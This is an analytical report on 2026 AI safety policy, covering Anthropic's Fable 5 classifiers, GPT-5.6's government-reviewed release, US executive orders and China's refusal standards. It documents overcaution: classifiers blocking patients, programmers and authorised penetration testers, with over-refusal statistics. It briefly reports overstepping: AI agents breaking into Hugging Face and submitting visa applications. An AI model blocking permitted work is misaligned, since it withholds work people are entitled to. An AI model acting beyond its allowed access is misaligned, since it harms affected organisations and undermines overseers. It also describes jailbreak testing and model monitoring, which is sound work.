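Companies could plan for a steady 5% loss more easily than for blocks whose cause users have to guess. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found that users could not ask Fable about its own system card. The card's long discussions of biological weapons and software exploits probably set off the classifiers, but a user who wanted a summary of this public document had no harmful purpose and no obvious way to rephrase the request.

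Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling researcher at the Gates Foundation, filed a bug report about Claude Code switching models. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes the switch as silent and reports that some users were switched on their first message. The article is second-hand, and its headline is misleading because the 5% figure covers all blocks, not just blocked greetings. Anthropic had promised to inform users of every fallback. The article's description is compatible with that promise if Claude Code recorded the switch somewhere Famulare was unlikely to look.

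The hidden safeguard on requests about building advanced language models was worse in this respect. At launch, Anthropic altered the model's abilities as it ran, and early prototypes of the method had repeatedly caused reasoning failures. A researcher who got a poor answer in those first days couldn't tell whether the question was too hard or Anthropic had weakened the model. Willison thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals.

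Anthropic changed the classifiers on 1 July, 7 August and 1 September, which added to the uncertainty because a company that had measured its fallback rate in June had to measure it again each time. Ojeda points out that a workload near the restricted subjects will cost between the price of Fable 5 and that of the fallback model, so a customer can't estimate the bill without knowing how much of its traffic the classifiers will catch. He concludes that some teams in security or the life sciences might skip Fable 5 entirely.

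### What defenders and developers ran into

According to CyberScoop, some security professionals complained publicly that Fable 5 blocked much routine defensive work along with malicious requests. A tester who finds a flaw in a client's website often writes a small exploit to prove that the flaw is real, then runs it again after the repair to check that it no longer works. Under Anthropic's rules, Fable 5's classifiers block that exploit even with the client's permission. Anthropic had offered a public model without classifiers that block cyber requests as recently as Claude Opus 4.6, so experienced users could compare the two.

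Anthropic directed these customers to Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some safeguards for approved defenders. Opus 4.8 was usable but lacked the ability that made the new model attractive. In Anthropic's tests on open-source software, Mythos 5 found a crash-causing flaw in 80.0% of the programs and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%, a difference that could leave some flaws unrepaired.

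Developers who don't work in security can trigger the same classifiers, because ordinary programs contain passwords, permissions and network connections. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that security-sensitive words make refusal more likely even when the meaning stays the same, and developers can't avoid those words when repairing a login page.

The strictest closed models in *CyberDualEval* refused safe requests at rates far above Anthropic's 5%. The two findings don't conflict, because Saebo and colleagues sent only security requests, many of them borderline, while Anthropic averaged over all customer use. Neither study measured everyday debugging separately, so they can't show how much more often the July classifier interrupted programmers.

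Anthropic does report that, in its tests, the model itself very rarely declines harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Those tests cover general usage policy, user wellbeing and political bias, so they provide little evidence about the separate classifiers that screen for hacking. The distinction would matter little to a user who can't see which part of the system declined a request.

### How Anthropic loosened the safeguards

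Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards first. The broad launch classifier had blocked requests even from patients trying to understand a lab result. According to Anthropic, its staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, described harmless uses in detail, and consulted experts inside and outside the company. They then retrained the classifier on new examples based on the revised rules and checked that it still generally flagged harmful requests and research that could serve both medicine and weapons.

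In Anthropic's tests, the 7 August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Patients, students and doctors benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to an Opus model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company now gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.1 through a separate programme, which had enrolled its first participants by September.

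In September, Anthropic described the same improvement more narrowly, saying that the classifiers fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, not that biology fallbacks fell 85% overall. Both claims could be true if elementary questions made up nearly all the earlier fallbacks, but a working biologist should expect much less than an 85% improvement.

Anthropic describes the 60% drop it announced with Fable 5.1 as a drop in both cyber false positives and interruptions in Claude Code. It attributes part of the drop to allowing vulnerability searches in source code. The earlier classifier deliberately blocked many of those searches, so the drop reflects a change of policy as well as an improvement in accuracy.

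In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic counts a blocked request as a false positive only if the classifier was not intended to block it. The classifier is meant to stop penetration testing, so blocking an authorised tester does not count. It would count under the usual, broader definition, and the false positive rate would be higher.

A 60% cut reduces the problem for long tasks but doesn't remove it. If it lowered the hypothetical block rate above from 0.1% to 0.04%, the chance of at least one block during a 1,000-request run would fall from 63% to 33%.

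Anthropic also compared its models on defensive programming, such as repairing known flaws and responding to a break-in. It sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. On defensive searches for vulnerabilities, Fable 5.1 did about as well as Opus 5.

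Real traffic makes this a better test than invented questions would. But the sample came from users of weaker models, who may give those models shorter or simpler tasks than they would give Fable 5.1. Anthropic also wrote the policy that the grading model applied, so the test measures how well the classifier follows Anthropic's rules, not whether defenders would agree with those rules.

### Did the safety margin make general release possible?

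Anthropic defends the restrictions by saying that a wide safety margin let it offer the model to the public at all. Fable 5 hands over to Opus about 5% of the time. thezvi argues that the alternative for customers was using Opus all of the time, because Anthropic was not going to sell Mythos 5, which has no such fallbacks, to everyone.

The June benchmarks support this. Fable 5, with its safeguards on, beat Opus 4.8 on every test in Anthropic's launch summary that gives scores for both. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, which checks whether a model's code is good enough for real projects, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. A programmer who was occasionally blocked was still much better off using Fable 5 for such work. The safeguards held up reasonably well in FAR.AI's tests, which found no universal jailbreak, but the tests can't separate the margin's contribution from that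 of the other layers.

The argument is weaker for people whose daily work lies inside the margin. thezvi describes the safeguards as firing about 5% of the time on a user's "natural set of queries", but Fable 5 passes most of a penetration tester's natural queries to Opus 4.8. Penetration testers could use Opus 4.8 directly, or pay more to reach it through Fable 5 and accept 30 days of data retention. Because defenders could stay with the older model, the release did not take much away from them, but they got little benefit from the new model's skill.

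Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. The biology update removed most of the excess blocking 59 days after release, and Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests. If so, much of the original overblocking came from releasing the model earlier and wasn't permanently necessary for safety. Users outside biology gained about six weeks of use, not counting the 18 days when nobody had access. Whether the earlier release was worth the frustration depends on the user, and for a biologist who could have waited until August it probably wasn't.

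The alternative to Fable 5 improved as well. In Anthropic's September comparison, Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on five of seven benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it scored 52.3% against 42.0%. Anthropic did not publish scores for Mythos 5 in that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from Fable 5's safeguards and how much from its age. Either way, customers choosing between the two models in September could get better results on most of those tests from Opus 5, which also interrupted them less often.

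## Requests instead of orders: GPT-5.6 and the June 2026 executive order

The export-control order on Fable 5 threatened criminal penalties, but in the same month OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-5.6, at the US government's request. Officials were also setting up a voluntary system for examining advanced models before release. President Donald Trump had ordered that system on 2 June, ten days before the Fable 5 order, so it was not a reaction to the shutdown.

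### What Trump ordered on 2 June

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, directs officials on what to set up and lets companies choose whether to take part.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* links the order to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that in April found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. It reports that an early draft would have made the review compulsory. A later draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, gave the government 90 days of access. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, he said he didn't want the government to slow innovation. The version he signed cut the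 period to 30 days.

The order concerns "covered frontier models", a label unrelated to Anthropic's "Covered Models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their hacking ability. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not qualify. The order sets no public threshold that a company could check its model against.

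Trump gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary part with developers. It has three steps:

1. A developer and the government work out whether a model still in development qualifies.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners.

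The 30 days in the executive order come before the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before general release. The order doesn't limit how long partners then have exclusive access, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The same part of the order says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. Some officials had earlier talked about an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, and Tech Policy Press notes that both the May draft and the final text forbid this approach. But the clause limits only what that section of the order authorises, and another clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence requirement on Fable 5 ten days later without contradicting the order's wording. The order also creates no rights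 that a court can enforce, so a company couldn't use it to sue over the requirement.

Trump also told the Treasury to work with the NSA, the National Cyber Director and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs should go out first. If two companies' models found the same flaw in software that rural hospitals use, the clearinghouse could confirm it once and help distribute a single patch. It deals with flaws in ordinary software, so it does not cover jailbreaks like the one Amazon reported in Fable 5.

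Other provisions help small hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, and direct prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order does not limit what a model may answer.

Officials already had a way to test models early. OpenAI and Anthropic had submitted theirs to CAISI since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same shortly before the order. The Next Web noted that these agreements were voluntary and had no basis in statute. The order keeps the voluntary approach but lets the NSA decide which models matter and leaves the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, with a consulting role. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the arrangement "voluntary in form", but says it builds "significant institutional architecture" and marks the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating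 frontier models before release.

### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 was ready before the framework. OpenAI had spent about a month showing the model to officials, including at chief executive Sam Altman's White House meetings in early June. The company knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

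On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told staff that the model would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request, The Information reported. Quartz (2026) traces the request to the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology policy office, and says the government wanted to test the security of new models before a wider release. One source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6's abilities resembled those of Mythos 5. Lutnick also met Altman on 24 June, reportedly to confirm that agencies across the government had examined the model and approved it. Techopedia adds a second-hand report that Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval.

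OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June to about 20 companies. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Late on 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview opened. OpenAI had broadly followed the steps the order envisaged, giving the government early access and then releasing the model to selected partners, before the agencies had finished the framework.

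Accounts of who chose the partners differ. OpenAI's launch post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo is the better evidence, since Altman was explaining to his own employees how the launch would work, while the public post had to avoid offending officials. Together they suggest that OpenAI proposed names and the government could reject them. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI disclosed neither the partners' names nor their types of organisation, so outsiders can't tell whether hospitals and utilities got priority over large technology companies.

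The limit covered all three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI reports strong gains for all three on a test of exploit writing. Hacking ability can improve separately from overall performance, which could justify restricting Terra even though OpenAI describes its overall performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, a model already on sale.

Bloomberg reported, and The Stack repeated, that the 20 partners could reach the model through Amazon Bedrock, among other routes. OpenAI also offered the preview through its own API and its coding tool, Codex. As with the approved list for Mythos 5, a platform could apply the limit account by account, without checking anyone's nationality.

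### What OpenAI and the government tested

OpenAI published a fairly detailed account of its safeguards. It trains GPT-5.6 to refuse forbidden cyber requests, and classifiers check the output as the model writes it. In higher-risk cases, the system pauses the answer while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation, and withholds the answer if that model judges it forbidden. A flagged request can also lead OpenAI to review the rest of the account's activity. A GPT-5.6 user may wait and then get a refusal, instead of the weaker model's answer that a Fable 5 user on Claude.ai gets after a block.

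OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, the same as running 1,000 of them nonstop for about 29 days. It also hired outside experts to attack the safeguards by hand. OpenAI does not say in the post how many jailbreaks these efforts found. FAR.AI's independent search later that summer found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives some support to OpenAI's claims.

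OpenAI also tested how much damage Sol could do. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell short of "Critical", the top cyber level in its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's risk thresholds. The company acknowledged that benchmarks can't capture every way someone might use a model.

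The government has published nothing comparable about CAISI's work. Nobody outside the talks knows whether CAISI focused on Sol's hacking ability or its safeguards, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether legitimate users could still do normal work, and it warned them to expect some wrong refusals and delays. The preview was a limited test because its twenty hand-picked partners probably wrote fewer odd requests than millions of ordinary users would, and they were unlikely to attack the safeguards as a criminal would.

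### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI complied, but said in its launch post that government control of access should not become "the long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI sells access, so it had a commercial reason to object. Security professionals made the same point about defenders in the case of Fable 5, and it has some force here because, by OpenAI's own assessment, Sol is better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks.

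Altman told staff that he would work with the government on something more sustainable. OpenAI presented the preview as a temporary step until officials finished the framework. It objected to officials deciding who could buy a finished product, but not to government testing, which it had accepted for years.

### What makes a request binding

Fortune reports that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. In July, a White House official went further and denied that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide timing and scope. This is correct as a statement of law, since OpenAI would have broken no rule by putting GPT-5.6 on general sale on 26 June.

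It is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's actions. On 12 June, Anthropic had received a binding order within hours of resisting officials' request to withdraw Fable 5. When Altman spoke to his staff twelve days later, Fable 5 was still off the market and nobody had announced a date for its return. The Commerce Department could send OpenAI the same kind of letter. Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible, which makes sense only if OpenAI expected a wider initial release to cause trouble.

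OpenAI might have restricted Sol's release even without the government's request. It cites uncertainty about Sol's abilities as a reason for a phased release, and Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April. The request's clearest effects were to keep the number of partners small and to give the government a say over each one.

Complying also disrupted OpenAI less than the order had disrupted Anthropic. Delaying a launch doesn't take a model away from customers who already rely on it, and OpenAI's foreign employees could keep working on GPT-5.6 because no licence requirement applied to them. Both companies still ended up with a model limited to approved organisations, Anthropic under export law and OpenAI at the government's request. Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to its own list of organisations on 26 June, the day OpenAI's preview began.

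### Licensing without a statute, or a fast and flexible process?

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, argues against the arrangement in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). She writes that in the eight weeks after the executive order, the process had no published criteria or fixed timelines. In her view, its only basis was government pressure and the companies' likely judgment that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, but she objects to a review that depends on relationships and politics and could become permanent without any public say.

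A company applying for an ordinary licence can usually read the conditions beforehand, and may get reasons and a right of appeal if refused. OpenAI had to wait for officials in much the same way, but had none of these protections.

The main argument for informal requests is speed. The government examined GPT-5.6 and dropped its objections within two weeks of the preview, while a formal rule can take years to write and could be out of date before it takes effect. Officials could also tailor their demands to one model. Both sides seemed content in early July, when the companies and the government were praising each other for collaborating. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) said the praise concealed an avoidable scramble.

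The need for speed justified improvising in June, when the agencies were still writing the framework, but it is a weaker excuse after the White House finished the framework in early August and decided to keep it secret. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), officials showed companies the final text at a meeting but did not let them scan or photograph it, so companies have been working largely from memory. In September they still had basic questions, such as how to contact the government and which models count as covered. One source summarised the definition as the government telling companies that they know a new frontier model when they are making one.

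Some secrecy has a good reason, because publishing a hacking benchmark would help companies train their models to score well on it. De Mooy responds that export rules have long combined public thresholds with secret methods. A company selling encryption could look up the key length that triggered a review without learning how the government would assess its product. She suggests a public threshold for AI based on computing power or ability. It would be cruder than key length, since two models trained with the same computing power can differ a good deal at hacking, but it would at least tell developers when to contact the government.

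Secret criteria also make it hard to detect favouritism. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, said that letting officials help select the first users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why he worried. The government wanted fewer limits on its own use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the supply-chain-risk label that followed bars defence contractors from using its technology. A government can consistently believe that it should have abilities it would not want strangers to have, and the executive order lists advanced AI abilities for the nation among its aims. But a company that refuses officials as a supplier now has to ask other officials in the same administration for a favourable view of its next model, and it has no published standard to cite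 if they decline.

### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's own limits

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September and was the first that the company rated Critical for cyber risk. Axios reported on 1 September that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities. As a result, Astra refused nearly every request for a proof of concept or an exploit in the *CyberDualEval* tests, but still explained security flaws.

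OpenAI presented this limit as a decision under its own Preparedness Framework. The company restricted one set of abilities and released the rest to ordinary customers, whereas in June the public had to wait for the whole model. OpenAI rated the June model as the less dangerous of the two, but the government had asked for a tighter limit on it.

That comparison is incomplete because OpenAI also submitted Astra to the government for review before release. Altman called the process "productive". Officials may have pressed for the cyber limits or approved what OpenAI proposed. CBS News notes that neither side has to publish the results of a review or say whether one took place. A restriction that looks like company policy could therefore have begun as a government request without the public being able to know.

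### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration had just adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitments. Each company agrees to:

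- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, and make sure that they do not break into systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the results.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no legal penalty. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role in OpenAI's safety work, called the accord "no substitute for hard law". He pointed out that new models now arrive within weeks of each other.

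The accord adds little about what customers may do with a model. It mentions hacking once, in reference to models that break into systems by themselves, not users who ask for help with an attack. It also leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the three main cloud platforms for Claude. An outside auditor might still examine classifiers as part of a developer's controls, which would be a real improvement over the confidential reviews if the auditor could publish its findings.

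### Reporting incidents

The August framework contains no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by an unreleased model. This omission became awkward once OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Congress had passed no reporting law by September, and state laws may not cover such incidents. California, New York and Illinois each require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the Institute for Law & AI finds it "far from clear" that the Hugging Face breach met the legal definitions.

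Then Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems. In one, its AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. On 9 October, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) described the administration's response as a mandate. A week later, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that a new federal task force was telling AI companies to report incidents and had warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

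Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, gave a different impression on 17 October, when he said that a timely reporting process was a central priority. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes mandatory reporting as something the task force is still considering. "Mandate" is therefore too strong. The October statement is better understood as another request, but the language about what the government will tolerate gives companies a reason to treat it as more than that.

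Clayton has already used informal pressure in one case. He said officials "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to prevent a repeat. He also said that a developer cannot blame an autonomous agent for a break-in: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the task force will also consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. The task force's 120 days end in February 2027. Two bills would put parts of the system into law sooner if Congress passed them. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious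 incident.

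## China's refusal standards for domestic AI services

The US government never published a figure that Fable 5's safeguards had to meet. Chinese regulators have published such figures since 2024 for services offered to the public inside China, so providers there know in advance how many questions a model should refuse and how many it may refuse wrongly. But the figures mostly concern political and social content and barely cover the attack-related output that worried American officials.

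### The 2023 measures and the filing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services on 10 July 2023. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that in an earlier draft, officials wanted all training data to comply with China's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". This rule would have set companies back by months, because early Chinese models relied on open models such as Meta's Llama, whose training data included material from Reddit and Wikipedia that China censors. In the final version, officials applied the information controls only to output that the general public can see.

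Under that limit, these measures don't require a bank to control a model's answers when only its own analysts use it. If the bank puts the same model in an app for its customers, it is offering a service to the public and the controls apply.

A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also file with the authorities before launch, and the filing includes a safety assessment. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, sets out how the assessment works. The provider can test the service itself or hire an outside firm. It marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, supplies evidence, and explains any failure. If the provider does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal matters sign the report.

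Observers disagree about how much power the filing gives the state. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) refers to a "licencing regime". *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), from the policy consultancy Trivium China, finds no standard way for regulators to block a model before release or decide who gets it. Both descriptions could be accurate if the filing controls the public service but not the model itself. In that case, a developer that offers no public chatbot in China could still publish its model's weights.

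The rules are a burden for companies. When Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, filed to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors that the rules made it a gatekeeper against information the government considers illegal, and that regulators might not always find it compliant.

### The thresholds

The standard now in force is GB/T 45654-2025, published in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Two state agencies issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It is based on TC260's 2024 document and keeps the main figures, but several of them are no longer in the main text.

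| Figure | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list of at least 10,000 entries | Recommendation | Reference appendix |
| At least 90% of sampled output free of 31 listed risks | Requirement | Requirement |
| At least 95% refusal of questions the model should refuse | Requirement | Reference appendix |
| At most 5% refusal of questions the model should answer | Requirement | Reference appendix |
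| Suspension of users who keep entering forbidden material | After three times in a row or five in a day | After a number that the provider sets and announces |

The change matters less than it appears from the table. Under the testing method in the reference appendix, a model's output passes only if it meets all three figures (90%, 95% and 5%). A provider whose assessor follows the appendix therefore faces the same limits as in 2024.

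Even the main text is not strictly binding. The Chinese law firm Fangda Partners explains in Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) that national standards are generally not mandatory but are a good guide to complying with the laws behind them. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard doubts that its stricter measures are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. Still, the drafters wrote the standard to support the filing, so a provider that ignores it has to persuade officials in some other way.

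Providers use the keyword list to block words, filter training data and spot-check answers. The list must contain at least 10,000 keywords and cover 17 of the 31 risks, with at least 200 keywords for each of eight political and social risks and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, and the provider chooses the rest. The provider should update the list at least once a week.

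For the refusal test, the provider writes a bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer. An assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank and puts them to the model. With 300 from each, the model passes if it refuses at least 285 from the first bank and at most 15 from the second.

A sample of 300 questions is small for distinguishing a good service from a slightly worse one. A model that wrongly refuses 6% of the questions it should answer would still stay within the 15 allowed refusals more than a quarter of the time, and one that wrongly refuses 8% would do so about 3% of the time. The provider also writes the questions, so it can make both banks easy. An official or outside tester using separate questions would learn more.

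The 90% figure is the minimum share of answers that must be free of the 31 risks. An assessor puts at least 1,000 questions to the model and checks the answers, first by hand and then with keywords or classifiers. A model can pass without refusing much, as long as its answers are harmless. It can also pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000, which would be a very loose limit if those answers were working exploits.

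The standard defines "model-generated content" as what the model produces directly, before any other processing. Taken literally, this means a provider can't reach 90% by adding a filter to a model that produces unacceptable content, and has to train the model itself not to produce it.

### Why there is a ceiling on refusals

A provider that fears punishment for a single bad answer but expects none for an unhelpful one will refuse anything that looks risky. Without a limit on wrongful refusals, it could meet the 95% target by refusing every question. Under the 2025 standard, providers must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out forbidden material, and must answer all others.

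The ceiling on refusals applies to the subjects where over-blocking is most tempting. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each. In a bank of 500 questions, a keyword filter that rejected every question on several of these subjects would almost certainly fail, but one that rejected only questions on ethnic groups could still pass, because there may be as few as 20 of them. The state wants services to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

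A model that just meets both Chinese limits would get 0.90 (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) on the refusal quality score used in *CyberDualEval*, where the best model scored 0.724. *CyberDualEval* deliberately used difficult cases near the boundary, while providers in China can make their test questions as clear-cut as they like, so the higher score does not show that Chinese services separate good requests from bad ones more accurately. Such limits would be much harder to apply to hacking requests, because experts disagree about which ones are dangerous.

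The refusal ceiling also doesn't measure the quality of answers. If a student asks about a disputed event in Chinese history, a vague three-sentence reply doesn't count as a refusal and probably contains no listed risk either. The standard directs providers to reduce errors and align answers with common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception", but it sets no numerical threshold for this. A service could therefore give much worse answers on sensitive subjects and still meet every threshold.

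### What the 31 risks leave out

The standard sorts the risks into five groups:

- Eight concern content that conflicts with "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, violence or pornography, and spreading harmful falsehoods.
- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health.
- Five are commercial, including infringing intellectual property and disclosing trade secrets.
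- Seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy.
- Two apply to sensitive services such as medical or financial information, where an answer might be badly wrong or simply useless.

None of the 31 listed risks mentions malware, exploits or hacking. A request for code that breaks into a hospital's network might still come under "endangering national security", harm to another person's health, or the catch-all for content that laws and regulations prohibit. But the provider has to make that connection itself, and the standard doesn't require any hacking questions in its tests. At least 340 of the 500 questions a model should refuse must come from the first two groups, and the provider can choose the rest.

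TC260's 2024 document told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and to the danger that someone might use a model to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The document set no test or threshold for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the instruction. Providers must watch for attacks on the model, such as hidden instructions in a prompt or attempts to steal data, but these rules protect the service, not people harmed by its output.

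The instruction to answer all other questions makes the omission more awkward. A tester's request to turn a known flaw into a working exploit is not obviously extreme and may not involve any of the listed risks, so on a strict reading the provider should answer it. Regulators may never enforce the clause that way, but the text gives little support to a cautious provider that wants to refuse exploit requests, as Anthropic does.

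DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's behaviour is consistent with this gap. In *CyberDualEval*, the open-weight model, whose developer helped draft the 2025 standard, readily turned the most dangerous proofs of concept into working exploits. This does not prove the standard caused the behaviour, since a model's willingness to help with exploits also depends on its developer's priorities.

### The layers a provider uses

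Providers combine several methods, most of which resemble the layers around Fable 5. The Chinese rules also cover training data and the treatment of individual users.

Before training, the provider samples each data source and rejects any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", then filters the rest with keywords, classifiers and manual checks. In the final test, at least 96% of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 items must be clean, as must at least 98% of a larger sample checked by software. The 2023 measures had dropped the requirement that all training data comply with information controls, and these thresholds restore much of it in a milder form. In December 2025, officials proposed the full requirement again in draft rules for companion chatbots.

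During training, the provider treats safety as one of the main measures of answer quality. It can keep a bank of questions that provoke risky output, train the model on better answers, and retest it after each update.

Once the service is running, the provider uses keywords and classifiers to screen what users type. Staff monitor and improve the service, and the provider suspends users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. A provider can also screen the answer and replace it with a stock refusal, but the standard does not prescribe replacement for online services. For models that run on a user's own device, such as an offline assistant on a phone, the standard does require output checks with keyword lists or similar tools. The device must log these checks and update its lists whenever it goes online.

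*Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued jointly with the state planning agency, tells government departments to control inputs and outputs with rules, software that analyses meaning, and other models. For common tasks such as answering citizens' questions, departments should use only products whose providers have completed the filing.

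### Who is responsible on another company's cloud

The 2025 standard places the duties on the "service provider", which means any organisation or person that offers generative AI to the public through a chat window, an API or similar means. A provider need not own the model or the servers. If a travel company builds a public trip planner on Alibaba's Qwen model and runs it on Alibaba's cloud, the travel company is a provider. Alibaba is also a provider if it offers the API to the public, and it must then use its technical documentation to publish the service's limits, a summary of the model and what personal data it collects.

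This leaves the travel company responsible for a model it did not train. It can check what users type and suspend users, but it can't inspect Alibaba's training data. In 2024, TC260 required anyone building on a third party's model to use one that had already completed the filing, so that the developer's assessment covers the parts the customer can't see. The 2025 standard does not repeat this rule, though the government guidelines follow the same principle.

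Neither document gives separate duties to a cloud platform that only rents out machines. In China the state sets the duties and assigns them to whoever offers the service, whereas on Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic sets the minimum safeguards for Claude and passes them to the platform by contract. The Chinese arrangement makes it easier to find someone to hold responsible, but a small company offering the service may be the least able to fix a bad answer.

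### Hosted services and downloaded weights

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the same model can run on a filtered domestic service and on a computer in another country. Only some of the restriction layers are included in the published weights.

| Layer | Present in the domestic service | Present in the downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes | Yes |
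| Training to give safe answers | Yes | Yes, until someone retrains the model |
| Screening of users' questions | Yes | No |
| Screening or replacement of answers | If the provider uses it | No |
| Suspension of users and monitoring by staff | Yes | No |

If the developer tested the raw model against the 90% figure, as the standard's definition implies, the downloaded copy should still avoid many sensitive subjects. If the developer instead relied mainly on filters, the copy will answer questions that the domestic service blocks. Asking both versions the same questions in the same language would show which approach the developer took, but only if they are the same release. Otherwise, later training could explain the difference.

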